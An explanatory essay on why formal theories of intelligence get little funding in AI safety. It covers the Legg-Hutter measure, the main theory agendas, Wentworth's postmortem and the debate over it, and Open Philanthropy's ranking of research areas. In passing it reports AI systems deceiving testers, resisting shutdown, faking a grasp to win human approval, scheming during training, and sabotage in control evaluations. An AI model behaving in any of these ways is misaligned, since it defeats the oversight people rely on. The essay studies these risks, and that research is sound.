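# Funding and career incentives for formal theories of intelligence in AI safety research

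## What formal theories of intelligence are and how AI safety research is paid for

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Most researchers in the field run experiments on existing AI models. A much smaller group works on formal theories of intelligence, which are mathematical accounts of what an intelligent agent is, what it would do, or what it must contain.

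People in the field disagree about whether that small share is a mistake. The disagreement mixes the question of whether theory deserves more support with the question of whether its small share results from bad incentives, meaning grants, jobs and publications that reward other work for the wrong reasons. Funders could misjudge theory and give it too little money even if everyone's incentives were sound. Incentives could also be badly skewed against a kind of theory that would achieve little anyway.

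Technical AI safety is a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of about 620 full-time researchers in 2025, compared with an earlier projection of 484.

Definitions of alignment vary a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines it as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, without specifying whether these are a developer's, a user's or a whole society's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A model's behaviour is easier to observe than its goals, and it is hard even to say what it would mean for a program to have a goal. Many theorists start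 with these problems.

### Experiments on models, theories of agents

Empirical work means experiments on existing AI models, usually large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then produce text themselves. In one line of experiments, researchers take a trained model and train it a little further on a narrow set of bad examples. They then ask it questions unrelated to those examples and count how often it deceives, gives harmful advice or resists shutdown. Some models start to behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment, and this finding led to many follow-up experiments. A yearly survey of the field lists this research under *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, next to projects that filter harmful material out of training data or write rules for models to follow. Other researchers study the numbers inside a model to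 work out how it produces its answers, which is called interpretability. In both kinds of experiment the model already exists, so other people with access to it can repeat the test.

A formal theory starts from definitions and proceeds by proof. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes this work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. Altair plans no experiments, and compares asking for one to asking why nobody has soldered up a prototype. The powerful agents that the theory concerns do not exist yet, and Altair thinks they are too dangerous to build just for a test. Altair also thinks existing models do not display the phenomenon being studied.

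Altair also distinguishes this work from pure mathematics, whose theorems need not match anything in the world. Altair wants to describe real agents and is still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones for doing so. Altair's model is Alan Turing's 1936 work, which settled what computation is before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair does not object to experiments elsewhere in AI safety, where researchers ask different questions, such as how to interpret existing models or in what ways they are dangerous.

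### A worked example: the Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known formal definition of intelligence comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). The paper starts from the informal statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and gives each part of it a mathematical meaning. Hutter had supervised Legg's doctorate, and Legg later co-founded DeepMind.

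An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. Chess fits this scheme, and so, less obviously, does writing a novel.

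There are infinitely many such environments, so a plain average is impossible and some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter let the simple ones count for more. They measure simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment (mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity). Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's score is then

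Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and the sum runs over all the environments.

A toy version with only two environments shows how it works. In Repeat, the agent earns reward for doing the same thing as last time, and in Alternate, for doing something different. Suppose the shortest programs for Repeat and Alternate are 3 and 5 bits long (real programs would be longer), and the agent is good at Repeat and poor at Alternate.

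| Environment | K (bits) | Weight, 2^(−K) | Expected reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| Alternate | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.4 | 0.0125 |
| Score | | | | 0.125 |

Nine tenths of the score comes from Repeat. An agent that collected all the reward available in both environments would score 0.15625. Because of the same weighting, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

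K cannot be computed in general. To find it, a searcher would run all programs in order of length and stop at the first that reproduces the environment. But some programs never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. Suppose the searcher has a 5-bit program for Alternate while a 4-bit program is still running. The shorter program might eventually produce Alternate, or it might run for ever. Any program that works gives an upper limit on K, but no procedure can confirm in every case that this limit is the true value.

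K also depends on the programming language, known as the reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That hardly matters for long programs but can matter a great deal for short ones. In a language where Alternate needs 3 bits and Repeat needs 5, the score of the agent in the table drops from 0.125 to about 0.078. A rival that earns 0.5 in Repeat and 0.9 in Alternate would score about 0.091 in the original language and 0.128 in the new one, so changing the language reverses the ranking of the two agents.

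Legg and Hutter said they had written a definition of intelligence, not a practical test for it, and they defended the distinction by comparing it to randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but if mathematicians defined "random" as "passes these particular tests", someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the idea cleanly and accept that any test will fall short of it.

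Legg later tried to build such a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the original measure "not suitable for evaluating real-world agents directly" and replace its infinite sum with a sample. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, to which they added one that writes a random symbol. They ran each program as an environment and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of randomly generating a given program, so the sampling itself applies the weighting. To get around the halting problem, they discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action; about 90% of programs stayed within the limit. They tested artificial learning programs of the period. They expected the choice of reference machine to affect the results.

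The definition does not specify how to score a large language model. A researcher would have to choose a reference machine, sample some environments, and decide how to turn observations and rewards into text that the model can read. The score would measure how much reward the model can collect, not whether it would pursue what people intend. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, see a significant gap between this theory and today's AI practice. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine.

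### The main strands of theory

Six strands come up repeatedly in arguments about funding.

- AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, the one with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, favours the simple ones, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the best expected total reward. Nobody can compute it either.
- Agent foundations seeks accounts of agents, goals and reasoning. Typical topics in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* are decision theory, the reasoning of agents with limited resources, and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, pioneered the subject and made it a main focus from 2013; it closed its team in 2024.
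- The learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy leads, aims at one mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems, with an exact statement of what it means for two agents to be aligned.
- Natural abstractions, a programme that John Wentworth started, is a search for a theory of how learners form concepts, and of when one learner's concepts translate into another's.
- Singular learning theory comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe. It relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible parameter settings, and some safety researchers use it to study how structure forms during training.
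- Computational mechanics comes from physics. It is a formal account of how systems extract and represent the causal structure of the processes around them.

Some of these strands were developed in response to others. AIXI is uncomputable, so it falls outside the class of computable environments that it reasons about. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it therefore cannot consider itself as part of its own world, and limitations of this sort prompted other frameworks, some from MIRI. The problem that AIXI leaves out is called embedded agency.

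Theory also overlaps with experiment. People who work on singular learning theory and computational mechanics often test their predictions on small neural networks, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of research agendas, groups both with interpretability. Its *Theory* chapter covers nine other agendas, including agent foundations, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda, and lists 65 papers across them. By the survey's estimate, most of these agendas have between one and ten full-time researchers, and the learning-theoretic agenda has three.

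### Who pays, and how people get in

Four sources fund nearly all of this work, both theoretical and empirical. The largest AI companies employ safety researchers directly and pay them from the same revenue and investment that fund model development. OpenAI's backers, for instance, include Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. Much of OpenAI's public safety work appears in its system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Companies also employ some theorists. *From AGI to ASI* has fourteen authors, including Legg and Hutter, and all of them list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

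Philanthropic grants fund most of the independent nonprofits, as well as individuals who work alone. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants mainly for the donor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many to individuals. These funders differ considerably in how much they pay and how they judge theoretical proposals.

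Governments began funding AI safety research later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own researchers and runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outsiders. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds mathematical approaches to safety. Agencies like these usually seek research through a request for proposals, a public call that lists the research a funder wants to pay for and its conditions. Philanthropic funders also publish such calls.

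Universities pay professors to teach and do research and leave them fairly free to choose their subject. Outside grants usually pay for doctoral students, junior researchers and computing time, so a university theorist may still need a funder's approval to hire anyone.

People and projects often draw on several of these sources at once. Hutter holds posts at both the Australian National University and Google DeepMind. The learning-theoretic agenda, which has three researchers, has received money from SFF, Coefficient Giving and both British agencies.

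People usually enter the field through a training programme. The best known is MATS, which pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about three months and pays a stipend. Applicants tend to have a background in computer science, mathematics or physics, and some already hold a doctorate. The mentor normally proposes the project or helps to choose it, so the subjects studied depend largely on who the mentors are. Participants try to produce something they can show, such as a paper or a public write-up, and some stay longer to extend it.

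After that they apply for jobs at AI companies, AISI or the nonprofits, or they start a doctorate. Those who want to pursue their own ideas can ask a fund for a personal grant, which typically covers living costs for a few months to a year. When it runs out they apply again, and the funder looks at what they produced during the grant.

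## The view that incentives drive researchers away from necessary theory

Some theorists, along with a few people who came to theory from other parts of AI safety, think the field's neglect of theory is a grave mistake caused by bad incentives. They first have to show that theory is needed, because a field loses little by neglecting work it doesn't need.

### Why its holders think theory is necessary

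The argument starts from a worry about AI systems far more capable than today's. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, set it out in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities begin to generalise very widely, so that it becomes good at things nobody trained it to do. Its alignment would not generalise nearly as well, and many of the safeguards that worked until then would break.

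Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced creatures with hunger, sexual desire and love of children. For a very long time, those drives led them to reproduce. Then humans became much more intelligent and invented contraception. Their abilities still worked in the new circumstances, but their desires no longer matched what selection had favoured. Someone who had studied only early humans would have seen creatures that reliably had children, and might reasonably have expected this to continue.

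Experiments on current models could mislead in the same way. A model trained to be honest might pass every test because it aims to be honest, or only because it cannot yet construct a lie that the testers would miss. The two cases look the same until the model becomes clever enough to deceive people, and by then the test results are out of date. A good theory of what it means for a system to have an aim, and of which aims persist as its abilities increase, might let researchers tell the two cases apart beforehand.

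Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on agent foundations, cites the history of science as a reason to think that theoretical research done now could help align vastly more capable systems later. He argues that the best theories hold far outside the circumstances in which people devised them. Newton checked his laws against planets and tides, and engineers later used them to steer spacecraft. Ngo concedes that without examples like this, the strategy would be very speculative.

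John Wentworth, who started the natural abstractions programme, has concentrated on faults that testing does not reveal. Wentworth's series of posts *Why Not Just…* explains why each of several popular plans for alignment would fail. One post is about iterative design, the ordinary engineering practice of building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which works only when people can see what goes wrong. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers noticed this, but if a far more capable system found a trick that its overseers could not detect, every further round of training on their judgements would reward that trick.

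Testers can also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and Wentworth shares the plans online. Nobody thought to ask whether the design would also make a good bomb, though the model would have answered truthfully.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful system that did one enormously useful job with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the field has no idea how to get even that. He says the difficulty does not lie in proving a system aligned, matching human values exactly or reaching absolute certainty, so the argument does not depend on demanding perfection.

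These arguments give good reason to doubt that testing will be enough, but weaker reason to think that theory will fill the gap, since nobody has yet produced a theory that does. Some empirical researchers also think the gap may be smaller than it looks. They expect that reading a model's written reasoning, or building controls on the assumption that the model may misbehave, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can know beforehand that it will.

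### Wentworth's postmortem

The best-known account of how incentives have this effect is Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, posted in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's debate takes place. It opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Streetlighting has come to mean working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, whether or not it is the one that matters. Wentworth, who has largely given up an earlier hope that alignment was about to mature into a faster-moving science, thinks most of the field now does this.

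Wentworth's post explains how streetlighting took over but does not argue that it did, instead referring readers to Soares and to the *Why Not Just…* series for the arguments. The post therefore offers little to persuade anyone who doubts the diagnosis. Wentworth's complaint is also about easy and hard problems, which is a slightly different division from experiment and theory, and Wentworth says explicitly that theorists are not the only people who make headway on hard problems.

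In the selection model, two graduates, Alice and Bob, finish computer science degrees at a middling university and get a few months of support through MATS or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the evidence people can see may be false. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and the camera may still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob has small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure what it does for humanity's survival.

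Differences in renewal rates can compound quickly, as in this invented example. Suppose 100 people enter the field, 20 working on hard problems and 80 on easy ones. If 20% of the first group and 70% of the second continue at each of two rounds of renewal, about 1 person working on hard problems and 39 working on easy ones will remain.

| Stage | On hard problems | On easy problems | Hard share |
|---|---|---|---|
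| Newcomers | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After one round | 4 | 56 | 6.7% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 39.2 | 2% |

Sending more newcomers to hard problems barely helps if the renewal rates stay the same. If 50 of the 100 had started on hard problems, 2 of them would remain after two rounds, compared with 24.5 on easy problems, so about 7.5% of those remaining would be working on hard problems.

The calculation does not depend on how important the problems are. The share would fall to 2% whether hard problems were a hundred times as valuable as easy ones or worthless. Wentworth accepts this and notes that under the model the easy things might even be the right things to work on. So the small share of theorists does not by itself prove that the field has misallocated its people. Proving that would require separate evidence about what the missing work would have achieved.

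It is also unclear who in the story makes a mistake. Alice judges her position correctly, and so would a funder who declined to renew her funding. If the one in five who continue are those who have found a way to make progress, the renewal process works fairly well for hard problems, and the fault is that funders renew Bob's funding too readily.

Wentworth offers no counts of grants or renewals, so the evidence for the model is mostly personal testimony. One reader described working alone and unfunded on the hard version of the problem several times, for months at a time, and burning out each time. Another said junior researchers chase papers for longer than they should, and blamed short grants that require visible progress. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and disagrees with much of the postmortem, partly agreed. Kidd thought participants should not feel pushed into writing competitive grant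 applications so early in their careers, and wanted some to have one or two years to explore without a six-month grant deadline.

**Companies choosing their safety thinkers.** Wentworth applies the same idea to AI companies, but there the choice is between views. In Wentworth's story, Sam, the head of a company, wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. He meets two clever thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while Paul's position, read loosely, might sometimes permit it. Sam adopts a version of Paul's position, which drifts further towards racing as it spreads through the company. The names point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI. Sam could be sincere in this story, because he only has to find one of two serious arguments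 more convenient than the other.

**Flinching.** Selection explains who stays in the field, but Wentworth thinks newcomers also drift towards easy problems on their own. Carol starts out on Alice's problem. She notices that if someone or something tampers with the sensors, a fault can become undetectable, which removes both the training signal and any way of checking a solution. She briefly wonders whether it's possible to do without trustworthy sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she is thinking about the real problem. She sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier.

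Carol justifies her work afterwards. She may add an assumption that simplifies the problem and claim that it is impossible to solve otherwise. She may say that she only hopes for useful partial progress, or that her work will make near-term AI systems safe enough to solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He sees little point in arguing with any of these reasons, since someone who gives one up will soon find another.

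That last step makes the flinching model very hard to test. Carol gives the same reasons a careful person would give for working on a simpler case first, so Wentworth can tell the careful person from the one who flinched only by judging the research itself. One reader doubted that flinching happens much, because people in this community win respect for pointing out a new and serious difficulty. Another replied that it certainly does happen, and said that five years earlier researchers would openly admit that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends.

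Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment. In Wentworth's view, the main route into alignment in recent years has been the university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who Wentworth thinks lack the skill to see any way into the hard problems. Wentworth puts the skill needed at roughly that of a physics postdoc, someone a few years past a doctorate, but doesn't consider the doctorate itself necessary and has only an undergraduate degree. In a reply to a reader, Wentworth explained that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, and that people usually get started on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools.

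Wentworth would therefore recruit people at that level and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues would reward progress on hard problems. The model for this was ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment whose participants, Wentworth thought, were neither flinching nor dropping out. In the invented example, better recruits would raise the 20% renewal rate. If it reached 70%, the hard share would stay at 20% even if funders changed nothing.

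This works only if funders can see progress on hard problems within a grant or two. Several people who liked the postmortem doubted that they can. One pointed out that Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another concluded that if good work can go years without visible results, it is hard to know whom to fund.

### Objections and replies

Each year, LessWrong users score posts from the previous year on a scale from −9 to +9. Reviewers of the postmortem disagreed sharply. One gave it −4, judging it harmful on balance, and called most of it a complaint that other researchers have different taste. This reviewer thought that much so-called streetlighting was sensible attention to tractability, which is how much progress extra effort can be expected to bring, but agreed that people at AI companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.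 Another dismissed the post as "armchair psychologizing". A third gave it +4 and praised the accounts of recruitment and flinching, but objected that researchers can also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem directly.

The most serious criticism is that theorists do not agree on what the "hard problems" are, as the critic who wrote the −4 review pointed out in an earlier comment. Christiano, for example, answered Yudkowsky's list of lethalities with 27 disagreements. If the theorists' lists conflict, most of them must be at least partly wrong, and a researcher who refuses to turn away from a hard problem may spend years on an irrelevant one or on a doomed approach. The critic guessed that such stubbornness had done about as much damage in alignment as streetlighting. Another reader argued that Alice may have been the one who gave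 up at the first obstacle, since nobody has shown that messy, partial solutions cannot elicit latent knowledge.

Others said that Wentworth had misdescribed the people entering the field. According to Kidd, only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so MATS programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites. The organisers' reports are consistent with this. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) found that 88% of the 60 participants in summer 2023 already had a bachelor's degree and 13% had a doctorate. In the following winter's programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues found that 48% of the 63 participants were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level.

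Kidd is right that MATS does not mostly take undergraduates. Wentworth's claim about skill is easier to defend. Only about eight people in a group of 60 have doctorates, and Wentworth does not think a doctorate in machine learning provides the broad technical ability required. Some participants may also have joined a student club years before they applied.

The dispute has since moved on to whether MATS can recognise ability. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and its organisers believe that the standard has risen with every programme. A critic who had met several cohorts thought that the typical participant had got worse, and argued that a falling acceptance rate is what one would expect if more people were learning to look like good applicants.

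Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by Wentworth's praise for it but unhappy with how Wentworth used it. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but defended much mainstream work, including methods for identifying the concepts inside a model, research on debate, and demonstrations of alarming behaviour, which probably influence policy more than a long theoretical essay would. Gietelink Oldenziel argued that sweeping dismissals are unfair and make it harder to win support for theory.

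Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, replied that the mainstream work is valuable but no longer neglected, so an extra researcher adds much more by working on theory. Kosoy also had some sympathy for Wentworth's bluntness. But MIRI was already something like the separate community Wentworth proposes, and Kosoy, whose research MIRI once supported, remembers it as partly an echo chamber that paid too little attention to earlier research. Kosoy also attributed the small share of theory to MIRI's declaration of defeat, which led many people to conclude that anything resembling its approach was doomed. That explanation has little to do with grants or careers.

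Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that the field advances anyway because a few people do good work. Wentworth agreed that most work is poor but thought alignment's problem was worse because its poor work was also its most successful and most imitated. Gao answered that research on making AI more capable had followed much the same pattern. Academics largely ignored or disliked several papers that later proved decisive, including the one on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

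Gao and Wentworth then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Gao suggested that interpretability might grow into a real solution, and Wentworth basically agreed, saying it could plausibly be on course to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it probably has. This is a considerable concession, because interpretability is one of the main kinds of empirical work. Wentworth's remaining objection is mostly to efforts to make current models behave better.

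### Later restatements

Others have since taken up the argument. In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, published advice for people who want to work on the core problems despite these incentives. Benson-Tilsen had earlier granted that a field of streetlighters, who choose tractable problems over core ones, would eventually solve alignment by gradual accumulation, but expected this to take far too long.

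Ngo makes a broader and more historical version of the argument in a series of 2026 posts. In *Did the Alignment Community Underestimate Its Power*, a LessWrong contributor summarizes Ngo's claim: much of the alignment community made potentially fatal strategic errors that it can still correct. Ngo says one continuing error is "alignment" research that closely resembles research on making AI more capable, such as building AI systems to automate alignment research.

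In the second post, *What Just Happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo describes how incentives shape the reasons people give for their work. A researcher who justifies a project by its effect on the future has many possible futures to choose from, and will tend to pick one in which the project helps. Money, prestige or a strong wish to matter can influence this choice. Unlike Wentworth's Carol, who turns away from a problem because it is hard, the researchers Ngo has in mind may be tackling very hard engineering problems, but they can also easily find arguments that the work serves safety.

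Ngo also gives a real example to compare with Wentworth's Sam and Paul. Christiano argued that researchers could align AI systems built with existing methods without first understanding intelligence deeply, and then joined OpenAI. Several of Christiano's predictions about AI progress came true. According to Ngo, people took this as support for OpenAI's whole strategy, although Ngo understands that Christiano opposed part of it internally. Ngo found no public criticism of the company by Christiano from that period. Christiano has since defended the safety research done there, but Ngo finds the defense unconvincing.

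Ngo also proposes a different use for theory. Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe system from scratch, which made it look useless once ordinary neural networks would clearly produce powerful AI first. Ngo would use agent foundations to align those neural networks. If that is possible, theory could be useful even if companies build powerful AI first with their own methods, though Ngo has yet to show that it can be done.

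A researcher who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models objected that Ngo's idea of science would restrict the questions people may ask and overlook simple approaches. Ngo denied wanting any such restriction and praised the work of Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment by experiment. In this version of his view, Ngo favours research that tries to understand something surprising over research that tries to make the next system work, and many experiments are of the first kind.

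Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, agreed that incentives drive researchers away from theory and doubted that individuals could resist them for long. Kulveit said that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, but published none of them and went back to theory. The group got no credit for holding back, and for some years afterwards it had trouble raising money and keeping staff. In Kulveit's experience, status and money also distort what people believe, and intelligent people are just better at justifying those beliefs. Since the start of 2026 the group has had more funding, and it is now growing reasonably fast.

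## The view that theory gets little money because it makes little progress

Lack of progress may explain theory's small share of funding more simply than incentives do. If years of work on agents and goals have produced little that anyone can use, a funder that spends its next million on experiments is choosing sensibly, and such choices are enough to explain why so few theorists have grants. People who hold this view can accept most of Soares's case that theory is necessary, but they doubt that more money would produce it.

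Funders influenced by effective altruism usually compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), neglectedness (how little effort others are making) and tractability. Trainees who join Coefficient Giving's technical safety team write assessments using these criteria, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*.

Suppose a complete theory of agents would be worth 1,000 points and a dependable set of tests for AI models 100. Suppose also that an extra $1 million would bring the theory 0.1% closer to completion and the tests 2% closer. The money would then yield 1 point if spent on theory and 2 if spent on tests, so the tests would be the better investment even though the theory matters ten times as much. If the 0.1% were 0.3%, theory would yield 3 points and be the better investment. Nobody can come close to measuring that figure accurately enough to tell 0.1% from 0.3%.

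Kosoy points out that an extra researcher adds more where few people work. This is a good reason to raise the estimate for theory if the field is short of people, but extra people won't help much if it is short of ideas that lead to progress.

### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy published its ranking of research areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which invited proposals in 21 areas. It expected to spend roughly $40 million on them over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. Applicants first sent in 300 words, and those whose ideas looked strong then wrote a full proposal. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million.

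Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite research areas, put a dagger next to three where it would set a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid the daggers and ideally pick a star. Seven of the starred areas consist of work on existing language models. In one of them, control evaluations, one team of researchers plays a model trying to sabotage its developer, and another team tries to get useful work out of the model without letting the sabotage succeed.

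Theory appears in four places. In a separate guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) explained what it wanted from applicants in each.

| Area | Mark | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | Star | Methods that researchers can check against brute-force sampling |
| What training tends to produce | None | Claims that researchers verify on real neural networks |
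| Conceptual work on AI risk, including agency and intelligence | Dagger | For agency, a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects and, where possible, links to experiments |
| New plans for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | A strong case that the central problems are tractable, with some real-world feedback |

Wu and Hilton ask how to estimate the probability that a model misbehaves when the misbehaviour is too rare to find by random sampling. If a model does something terrible once in every 100 million uses, a team that tries a million random prompts has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if people use the model a billion times a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day.

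In one method, importance sampling, researchers search for prompts that make the behaviour more likely, count how often it happens on those prompts, and correct for having chosen them. This fails if nobody can find such prompts. Open Philanthropy was more enthusiastic about activation extrapolation, which uses the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Researchers measure how these numbers vary over ordinary prompts and estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the bad output.

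A researcher can first test the method on something that happens once in 10,000 uses, comparing the estimate with the count in a million samples, which would contain about 100 cases. Theorists seldom get such clear and regular evidence of whether their work is on the right track. Open Philanthropy called this kind of estimation one of its favourite topics for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

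Many different networks can fit the same training data. One might be honest, while another might scheme, meaning it behaves well only as long as it thinks it is in training. Whatever makes training produce one network rather than another is called inductive bias. Open Philanthropy wanted theories that would predict how likely scheming is, or when a model's good behaviour will fail to carry over to new situations.

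Open Philanthropy also thinks that, wherever possible, researchers should answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments rather than mathematics. It made an exception for questions that would need a search through every possible input. It also expected theory to matter more as models improve, because people may have reason to distrust what the models tell them. Applicants still had to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic conditions, and the funder preferred those who would test their theories on small models first and on real language models as early as possible.

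This insistence on real data also has a mathematical reason. The no free lunch theorem implies, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average across every possible problem. An explanation of why neural networks learn so well therefore has to include something about the data people give them. Legg and Hutter avoided the same problem by giving simple environments more weight, but this leaves open whether the real world resembles their weighting.

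Open Philanthropy said it "may also" fund research on the nature of agency and intelligence, the topic closest to agent foundations, if the work would help people understand the risks of AI. The topic gets a short passage at the end of a broader area that also covers essays on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's examples included how to identify an agent, whether an AI system could represent its goals separately from its beliefs, and which kinds of superintelligent mind would keep their own goals after reflecting on them.

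Open Philanthropy offered three- or six-month planning grants for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The grants would pay someone to write a fuller proposal and look for co-founders, a fairly cheap way to find out whether an unusual idea deserves more funding.

Despite the marks, Open Philanthropy sees a need for theory. In its call, it predicted that many current safety techniques would fail once AI systems could outsmart their overseers, and it thought that lasting ones seemed to require "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems". It pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories, not trial and error. So it agrees with Soares about much of the problem, but it prefers theories of existing neural networks, which researchers can test now, to theories of agents in general.

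### Why agency got a dagger

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its high bar on agency research. It wrote that the subject "has historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that Open Philanthropy "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

The remark about appeal is a claim that the subject fascinated clever people, who worked on it for years and got less out of it than they should have. Physicists make similar complaints about string theory. Open Philanthropy did not list the results or failures it had in mind, though it had earlier funded MIRI and so had some experience to go on. It said that progress on agency had been extremely difficult and cut off from real AI systems. It conceded that this was partly because the research concerns powerful systems that do not exist yet, which is also Altair's explanation.

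Open Philanthropy worries that people drift towards foundational problems because they enjoy them, which is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's view that people drift away from hard problems because they have nothing to show for their work. Both could be true in the same field. A mathematician might take up agent foundations because it is beautiful and lose a grant two years later for having no results, but neither the motive nor the lost grant would show whether the work was worth doing.

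The admission about expertise concerns the funder, and an example shows why that is a separate matter. Suppose 100 theory proposals arrive and 20 are good, each worth 6 units. The other 80 are worth nothing, and a typical grant for experiments is worth 2 units.

| Reviewer | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded | Average value of a theory grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells good from bad | 20 | 0 | 6 |
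| Accepts 80% of the good and 20% of the bad | 16 | 16 | 3 |
| Cannot tell, and accepts 20% of each | 4 | 16 | 1.2 |

A funder should put its money into experiments if it relies on the reviewer who cannot tell good theory proposals from bad ones, and into theory if it relies on either of the other reviewers. The proposals are the same in every row, so a funder's decision not to fund theory because it lacks expertise is no evidence that theory is a poor investment.

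A reviewer who admits to being out of their depth is behaving well, so holding back for this reason is not a bad incentive in Wentworth's sense either. The theorist still goes without a grant, and when the reviewer works for the largest philanthropic funder in the field, the effect on the subject could be large. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its own evaluators knew, and said it was not meant to rank the most important research. If an applicant took the advice to choose another area, the evaluators would also lose a chance to learn what a good proposal on agency looks like.

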